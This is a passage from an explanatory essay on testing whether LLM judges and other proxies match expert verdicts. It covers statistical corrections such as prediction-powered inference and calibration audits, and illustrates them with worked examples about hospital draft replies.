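The test is also weak when one verdict is much more common than the others. The experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the news summaries in one dataset. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave every summary a 5 would pass, because it would at least tie on most of them. Mistral-v3, a small model, did pass on factual consistency because it gave 5s about as often as the experts did. Across all four qualities in that dataset, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.12.

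They solve this by giving cases with rare verdicts more weight. If physicians reject 10% of drafts, each rejected draft counts nine times as much as an accepted one. A program that accepts everything then earns only half the total weight. But weighting can't add information missing from the sample. By their formula, 100 drafts weighted this way are worth only about 36 equally weighted ones, because so much depends on the ten rejections.

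### A test with three legal experts

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the test to law exam answers using LEXam, a benchmark of 7,537 questions from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. Professors had written model answers to the open questions, and the LLM judges compared each AI-written answer with the professor's. Three models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) scored every answer, and the lowest score counted, which limits the effect of any one model scoring its own answers too high.

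Three legal experts independently scored 50 of the answers from 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had completed or were working on a doctorate. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. Fan and colleagues ran the test with ε set to zero, which gave the judge no allowance for being cheaper.

| Expert left out | Judge closer to the other two | Expert closer to the other two |
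|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 answers | 14 answers |
| Expert 2 | 34 answers | 16 answers |
| Expert 3 | 37 answers | 13 answers |

All three differences were significant, so the winning rate was 1.00. The combined judge was closer than the left-out expert 68% to 74% of the time. This is a very good result, because even a judge that made no errors would be closer only about 70% of the time if the experts' errors were independent and equally large.

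However, a winning rate of 1.00 means only that the judge beat three particular people. A judge that beats only 60% of comparable experts would still beat three randomly chosen ones 22% of the time. The three people in this test had all trained in the same legal system and were fairly early in their careers, so the test can't show whether the judge would agree as well with the professors who set the exams or with practicing lawyers.

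Fifty answers is also a small sample for a benchmark that covers 116 courses. If the judge made a certain kind of serious mistake on 2% of answers, a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing none. The test also measures only how often the judge is closer, not how far off its other scores are. A judge that was slightly closer on 36 answers and gave absurd scores to the other 14 would have the same record against Expert 1.

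Fan and colleagues compared several models and combinations with the experts before choosing this judge. If they used the same 50 answers to choose it and to test it, the result is probably somewhat too favorable. They also report that models differed most from people on answers where the experts disagreed most with each other. Those may be the answers on which a student or a client would most want a reliable verdict. As with the noise ceiling, a judge that shares the experts' mistakes would look better than it is.

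### When more than one rating is reasonable

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, and sometimes because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when raters have to choose one answer anyway. For example, a sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. A rater who recognizes both readings still has to mark it as toxic or not, and the label does not record that the other answer was also acceptable.

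Testing LLM judges by how often they agree with people's forced choices can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose a website's owners want to remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic. Of 100 comments, people consider 20 clearly toxic, 50 clearly harmless and 30 open to either reading. When they have to choose, they mark those 30 "not toxic". Two LLM judges both agree with people on the other 70 comments. The first classifies the 30 as harmless and marks them "not toxic", so its agreement is 100%. The second classifies them as open to either reading but marks them "toxic" when it has to choose, so its agreement is only 70%. The usual test would favor the first judge, which would leave up 30 comments that the owners want to remove.

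Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to handle ambiguous cases. A website for children might remove them, while a political forum might leave them up. In experiments on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen in the usual way performed up to about 30% worse than judges chosen with this method. On one task about toxic comments, the judge their method ranked best came second to last under the usual method.

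These results partly depend on an assumption about which other answers people would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of possibilities, based on how the language models behaved when they could select several answers. The best of the usual measures did nearly as well as the new method unless people who had marked "no" would also have accepted "yes" at least 20% to 30% of the time. The experiments therefore show that the problem could be serious, but not how often it is.

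The fix takes fairly little work. Developers can add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can ask raters to judge about 100 of the cases both ways and use the results to adjust the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having complete data.

### When evaluators change their minds about the criteria

People may not know exactly what they want until they have seen some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Who Validates the Validators?* after testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks. Nine people who used language models in their work graded a model's attempts to list the entities, such as companies, mentioned in tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit or add to.

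Grading changed the participants' criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Some participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two people at first required every listed entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to require only that most of them be. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent.

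Participants also discovered that they meant different things by the same words. All nine had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to leave out any company that appeared only in a hashtag, such as #Nike. Another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check for the hashtag symbol, which matched one person's grades but not the other's. Even a more capable model would have needed to know which rule each person had in mind.

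This was a small study of a single task that was not part of the participants' own work. Their criteria might settle after a few more hours of grading, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new systems produce new outputs. They compare this to teachers who revise a grading rubric as they discover which mistakes students make.

Some of these changes are improvements, as when participants worked out what they meant by a hashtag rule. The change to the proper noun rule is more worrying, because people may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. If a hospital's physicians gradually get used to vague replies, a proxy that accepts vague replies will seem to become more accurate.

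A developer can limit the problem by separating practice from testing. The physicians write down what they want before they see any drafts. They then grade a practice set, discuss unclear cases and revise the criteria. After that, they keep the criteria fixed and grade a new set of drafts for the test. Near the end, they grade a few of the early drafts again without seeing their previous verdicts. If they have become noticeably more lenient, the developer knows that the standard the proxy is meant to match has changed.

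### What a sound test includes

The test cases must be new to the proxy and to the people who built it. Developers often try many prompts and models and keep the one that agrees best with the experts, but some of that agreement will be luck. Suppose 20 judges each agree with physicians on 80% of drafts, and their errors are independent. On a set of 50 drafts, the highest-scoring judge will typically appear to agree on about 90%. A second set of drafts, which nobody looks at until the choice is final, would give an unbiased estimate of that judge's agreement rate. The new drafts should come from every system the developers plan to compare, because a test on only one system can't reveal the surrogate paradox.

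The proxy should also judge each test case more than once. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges often gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same outputs again. A single run can therefore make a judge look better or worse than it usually is.

The standard a proxy must meet depends on the decision it will inform. Suppose the developers want to block bad drafts. Two proxies each check 100 drafts, ten of which the physician would reject (these numbers are also invented).

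| | Cautious proxy | Lenient proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Good drafts wrongly rejected | 20 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Agreement with the physician | 79% | 94% |

The lenient proxy agrees with the physician much more often, but it lets three more bad drafts through, while the cautious proxy rejects 18 more good ones. The cautious proxy is therefore the better choice if sending a bad draft does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The hospital should decide how many times worse it considers a bad draft before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose a number that favors the cheaper or more convenient proxy.

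These figures would be very uncertain, because only ten of the drafts were bad. If a proxy catches eight of ten bad drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from about 44% to 97%. If it catches 40 of 50, the interval narrows to between 66% and 90%. If physicians reject 10% of drafts, they would have to read about 500 random drafts to find 50 bad ones. Developers can reduce this work by oversampling drafts that are likely to be bad, such as those on difficult subjects, as long as they correct for the oversampling when they estimate overall rates. They must also include drafts that the proxy accepted, because these contain the bad drafts it missed. Even if physicians read 100 accepted drafts and find no dangerous ones, as many as 3% of accepted drafts could still be dangerous.

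Subgroups need enough cases of their own for the same reason. If 5% of patients write in Spanish, a random sample of 500 drafts will include only about 25 replies to them. Even with 50 such replies and agreement on 45, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Developers who want to know whether the system serves these patients equally well should deliberately collect more. An average improvement, even in the true outcome, also doesn't rule out harm to some individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues on how many people a treatment could harm even though their surrogate results look good.

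Finally, the developers need a noise ceiling for the same decision, so they should have a second physician independently judge at least some of the drafts. If the proxy's job is to catch bad drafts, they should measure what share of the drafts rejected by one physician the other also rejects, rather than how often the physicians agree overall. If that share is 90%, a proxy that catches 60% is clearly worse than a colleague. If it is 65%, the proxy is nearly as good as a colleague, but the physicians don't agree on which replies are unacceptable, and they should probably settle that before anyone builds a proxy to imitate them.

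## How can a small sample of real judgments correct a proxy?

With a few hundred verdicts from target overseers, developers can estimate a proxy's average error, subtract it, and calculate how uncertain the result still is. But this correction doesn't make a mediocre proxy much more useful. An LLM judge that is no better at its task than the system it judges can at most halve the number of expert verdicts developers need. A correction that works for one system can also fail on the next, so developers need some new verdicts for each system.

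### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the hospital's LLM judge accepts 80% of 10,000 drafts, and the developers want to know what share physicians would accept. Physicians judge 200 of the drafts, chosen at random, as a gold sample:

| | Physicians accept | Physicians reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 122 | 36 | 158 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 34 | 42 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

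On these drafts the judge accepts 79% and the physicians accept 65%, so the judge is 14 points too lenient. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general way to use this information. For an average, the method (PPI for short) takes the judge's result on all the cases and adds the average error from the gold sample:

corrected estimate = judge's rate on all cases + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the gold sample)

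The corrected estimate is 80% + (65% − 79%) = 66%. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The margin of error has two sources, the judge's verdicts on all N cases and its errors on the n gold cases:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of its errors / n)

The first part is tiny because N is 10,000, and the second is much larger. The judge and the physicians disagree on 44 of the 200 drafts, so the errors have a variance of 0.20 and the estimate has a margin of about 6 points.

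The physicians' 200 verdicts alone would have given 65%, plus or minus 6.6 points, so adding 10,000 machine verdicts narrows the margin by less than half a point. The developers could have achieved the same precision with about 223 physician verdicts and no judge, so the judge saved them 23 physician verdicts. If they had relied on the judge alone, they would have reported 80%, plus or minus 0.8 points, which is a narrow margin around an estimate that is far too high.

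Plain PPI can even do worse than the gold sample alone. If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with the physicians', the correction would mostly add noise, and the 200 physician verdicts would be worth only about 115. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = w × PPI estimate + (1 − w) × experts' rate on the gold sample

The best weight w depends on how closely the judge's verdicts are related to the physicians'. For the hospital it is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 65.6%, plus or minus 5.8 points. With the judge's help, the 200 physician verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 264 would give alone. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero, and the developers use the physicians' average.

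The physicians must judge a random sample of the same drafts, and the developers must not have used the sampled drafts to build the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition. If the developers rewrote the prompt until the judge matched the physicians on these 200 drafts, its error on them would be smaller than on the other 9,800, and the correction would be too small.

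Developers can also use formulas from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate in advance how many expert verdicts they will need. To estimate the hospital's acceptance rate to within 3 points, physicians would have to review about 970 drafts without the judge and about 750 with it. A developer who counted the judge's verdicts as physicians' verdicts would plan far too small a study.

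PPI corrects only the average. The hospital learns that physicians would reject about a third of the drafts, but not which ones, so the judge gets no better at blocking bad replies or choosing the best of several drafts.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that uses a random gold sample can be more precise than PPI with the best weight. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of the expert verdicts by at most

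1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'.

| Correlation | Most that 200 expert verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

The hospital's judge has a correlation of just under 0.5, so having it read a million drafts instead of 10,000 would add almost nothing, while a better judge would help much more.

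A high correlation is hard to reach when the system under test is at least as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues find that if the judge agrees with the experts on at least 50% of cases, but no more often than the system succeeds, r² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of expert verdicts.

For example, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of those answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten correct ones, and can multiply the value of the expert verdicts by 1.8. If it instead accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, the factor is only 1.25.

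The factor is often below 2 even when the judge is better than the system. The hospital's judge agrees with physicians on 78% of drafts, more than the 65% they accept, but its factor is only 1.3. Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern on real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's factor was always below 2. On the MMLU exam questions, the factor for judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

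These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on any particular model. Judges have improved, but so have the systems that developers most want to test.

Without correction, a weaker judge can rank better systems lower. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by how often they agree with it. One model gets all the questions the judge gets right and half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. The judge also gives it 90%, because the model shares half of the judge's mistakes. The judge gives a perfect model only 80%, because that model shares none of its mistakes.

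The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 4. This is another reason to give judges reference answers or criteria written by experts. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results also apply to crowd workers. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the system, its labels are much less useful than expert labels.

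### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

PPI requires the gold sample to have the same mix of good and bad cases as the full set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an older formula that avoids this requirement. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it accepts) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it rejects).

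Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If a system's true success rate is 50%, this judge will accept 45 of every 50 good outputs and 15 of every 50 bad ones, or about 60% overall. If the true rate is 90%, it will accept 84%. The judge overrates the weaker system and underrates the stronger one, so a 40-point improvement looks like 24 points.

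Reversing this calculation gives the true rate:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hospital's judge accepted 122 of the 130 drafts that physicians accepted, a sensitivity of 93.8%. It rejected only 34 of the 70 that physicians rejected, a specificity of 48.6%. The formula gives (0.800 + 0.486 − 1) / (0.938 + 0.486 − 1), or about 67%.

This is close to the PPI estimate, but its margin of error is about 11 points, wider than the 6.6 points from the physicians' verdicts alone. Dividing by 0.42 more than doubles any error in the numerator. The method also doesn't use the physicians' 65% acceptance rate on a random sample.

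The formula is more useful than PPI when the gold sample isn't random. Developers may include extra bad drafts to learn how many the judge misses. Suppose the physicians had accepted half of the gold sample. The judge would have accepted about 73% of it, and PPI would have subtracted 23 points instead of 14, giving an estimate of 57%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity would have been about the same, so the formula would still have given 67%. Developers can also use PPI if they know how likely each draft was to enter the sample and weight the cases accordingly.

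When developers can influence the mix of cases, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad ones. The results show whether sensitivity or specificity contributes more to the uncertainty, and the developers can then collect more of the cases used to estimate that one.

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not be true for a new system. In the earlier example of the surrogate paradox, the proxy had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 72% on system A's drafts, and it accepted 90% of system B's drafts. Correcting that rate with system A's figures gives an impossible estimate of 111%, when physicians accepted 70%.

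A plausible result can be as misleading as an impossible one, and its error is harder to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected estimates and their intervals can be unstable when the gold sample is small. Diagnostic checks can show that a comparison is unreliable, but they can't fully repair it if the judge is poor.

### How many respondents a language model is worth

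A pollster who uses synthetic respondents may have no human answers to a new question but many to older ones. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses the older questions to measure how far to trust the synthetic answers.

Suppose 40% of the public supports a policy, but 60% of the synthetic respondents generated by a model do. With ten synthetic respondents, the usual 95% confidence interval is 60% plus or minus 30 points, which includes the true figure. With 100, the margin is 10 points and the interval excludes the true figure. With 1,000, the margin is 3 points, so the poll looks very precise, but it is still 20 points off because extra synthetic answers only give a better estimate of what the model would say.

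Huang and colleagues therefore limit how many synthetic answers the pollster uses:

1. Collect a set of similar questions that real people have already answered.
2. Have the model generate many synthetic answers to each one.
3. For each question, calculate a confidence interval from the first k synthetic answers, and check whether it contains the human average.
4. Find the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all the questions, as they must also do for every smaller k.
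5. Use that many synthetic answers for the new question.

For a 95% interval, the method allows misses on only 2.5% of the old questions, because the human averages come from samples and are slightly off too. By chance, about half of the intervals that miss the true public average will still contain the sample average, so those misses won't be counted.

The chosen number, k, also measures how well the model represents the public. Huang and colleagues imagine that the model contains a fixed group of real people and passes each question to one of them at random. The pollster can't learn more than that group knows, however often she asks. For yes-or-no questions, dividing k by a factor that the method uses to widen the intervals gives an estimate of the group's size.

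On a question that divides the public evenly, a random sample of 25 people has a standard error of 10 points, and a sample of 100 has a standard error of 5. A model whose estimates are typically off by 10 points is therefore roughly as accurate as a sample of 25 people, and one that is typically off by 5 points is roughly as accurate as a sample of 100. A pollster who can afford a few hundred real interviews would usually get better estimates from them than from a model.

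Huang and colleagues tested eight language models on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys and 412 math questions that students had answered on an educational website. The intervals missed the human results about as often as intended, or less often. How well the models represented people varied greatly by model and by subject, so a model's usefulness for opinion polls is a poor guide to its usefulness for predicting students' test results.

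The method works only if the new question resembles the old ones. A pollster who calibrates on health questions and then asks about a new technology has no guarantee that the interval will contain the true value. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, not for each one, and it is weak when there are few old questions. With 200 old questions, a nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only to contain the true value at least 85% of the time, although the intervals did better than that in the tests.

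### Causal Judge Evaluation

Developers often want to correct a judge once and then use it on many systems. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a procedure for checking whether this is safe.

The first step is calibration. The target overseers score a small share of one system's answers, and the developers fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into predictions of the overseers' scores. The curve can never fall as the judge's score rises. The developers can also include other information, such as answer length, in case the judge gives long answers too much credit.

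The developers then audit the calibration for each new system by collecting about 50 to 200 overseer verdicts on its answers and comparing them with the calibrated predictions. If the average error is close enough to zero to be due to chance, they can keep using the calibration. Otherwise, they recalibrate with verdicts on the new system or do not report an absolute level for it, though they may still be able to report a ranking.

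Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena and five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system told to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score, stood in for the target overseers.

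When the method used all the requests and had GPT-5 scores for only 5% of them, it put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order. Across all the sample sizes and shares of GPT-5 scores, it ordered an average of 94% of the pairs correctly.

The uncorrected judge already ranked 91% of the pairs correctly, so there was little room for improvement. Calibrating its scores raised that figure only to 92%, and adding answer length raised it to 94%. Part of the ranking was also easy, because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system.

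Correction made a much larger difference to the confidence intervals. Without it, none of the 95% intervals from the 50 repetitions contained the true average. They were narrow because the judge had scored thousands of answers, but they were centered on the wrong value, as an interval around the hospital's uncorrected estimate of 80% would be.

Even with calibrated scores, the intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time when the researchers treated the calibration curve as exact. They reached about 95% by adding the average remaining error, much as PPI does, and by refitting the curve on 2,000 random resamples of the data to see how much it varied. With few gold labels, most of the uncertainty came from the curve, so adding gold labels would have helped more than adding requests.

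The calibration passed the audit for three of the four new systems. It failed for the unhelpful one, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure therefore reported no level for that system, although it still ranked the system last. In a separate test on programming tasks, calibration also failed the audit when GPT-4o mini judged its own code.

The gold labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a small sample of GPT-5's scores can correct GPT-4.1 nano's scores to match GPT-5's, but it doesn't test whether either model's scores agree with people's judgments. If both models overrate the same kind of wrong answer, the audit can't detect it. Landesberg and Narayan say that human raters or measures of real use would normally provide the gold labels, and that their method doesn't determine who the right overseer is.

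Human labels would also change the costs. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that their method cost one-fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 score every answer, but this leaves out the audits. The calibration used about 250 gold labels, and auditing four more systems with 50 to 200 labels each would bring the total to between 450 and 1,050. The number of labels would affect the cost much more if physicians had to provide them.

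An audit of that size can also miss substantial errors. With yes-or-no verdicts and a judge as good as the hospital's, 200 labels would give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 8 points. With 50 labels, the error would have to be about 16 points for the same chance of detection. Developers should therefore report how large an error the audit could have missed.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing important subgroups separately, because errors in different groups can cancel out. They also recommend repeating audits over time, because the relationship between the judge's scores and the overseers' scores may change. Training a system against the judge is especially likely to change this relationship, as Goodhart's law predicts.

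The researchers also compared their method with the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend, using 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Both methods used the same number of gold labels. The intervals from both methods contained the true value about as often as they should have, but the average margin was 1.5 points for calibrated scores and 13.6 points for the formula. The formula did worse partly because it reduces each of the judge's scores to a yes or no.

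The formula was more accurate when the researchers changed the mix of cases in the gold sample. The first answer was better in about 51% of all the pairs. When this share was 30% or 70% in the gold sample, calibrated scores were off by about 14 points, while the formula's average error stayed below 1 point. Calibrated scores are therefore the better choice when the gold sample is random, but the formula is safer when developers can't control which cases the experts judge.

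### Screening judges without a gold sample

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used checks that need no expert verdicts to compare judges for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. They trained two small language models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on different amounts of data. Five LLM judges then scored the models' feedback on seven qualities. Three judges ran on the researchers' own hardware, which would keep patient information private, and two were commercial models.

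The researchers first decided which qualities a judge could reasonably score. They then looked for missing scores, scores outside the scale, and judges that gave every answer the same score. Next they tested whether each local judge agreed with the two commercial judges about as closely as those two agreed with each other, and whether any judge favored models from its own family. Finally, they checked whether the choice between the two coaches depended on which judge they used.

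Two of the local judges passed the agreement test on six of the seven qualities, and no judge clearly favored its own family. The comparison of the coaches was inconclusive. Granite had the higher average in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, but this was partly because some of Qwen's answers had been cut off. The checks revealed this problem and showed that one commercial judge had reported invented facts that no other judge had noticed.

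These checks cannot show whether the judge in that last finding raised false alarms or was the only one to detect real errors. Only someone who knows dental hygiene could settle this. DeShong and colleagues propose expert grading as the final stage but did not carry it out. Claude had written all the training examples and reference answers, so those were unchecked too.

The agreement test is also easier to pass with less data. A local judge passed if the researchers could not detect a difference between its agreement with the commercial judges and the commercial judges' agreement with each other. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the judges are equivalent. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within a small, predefined distance of zero.

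Statistical methods can sometimes estimate judges' accuracy from how often they agree with each other. Suppose three judges are equally accurate, on good and bad outputs alike, and each pair agrees on 82% of cases. If their errors are independent and they do better than chance, each must be right 90% of the time, since two such judges are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all three judges also made the same mistake on 15% of cases, 82% agreement would mean each was right only about 75% of the time. LLM judges do share mistakes, as the four overly lenient judges of medical answers did.

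*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) weakens the assumption that judges' errors are independent. Its method corrects results using three or more imperfect measurements of each case. It lets error rates depend on features of the text, such as how difficult it is to classify, so errors need to be independent only among cases with similar features. The method can therefore allow for difficult texts that cause all the judges to make more mistakes, but not for a shared bias unrelated to the features it uses. Adding poor judges can also make the results less stable. The paper recommends using the method alongside expert labels, which can test the independence assumption when the judges' agreement alone can't.
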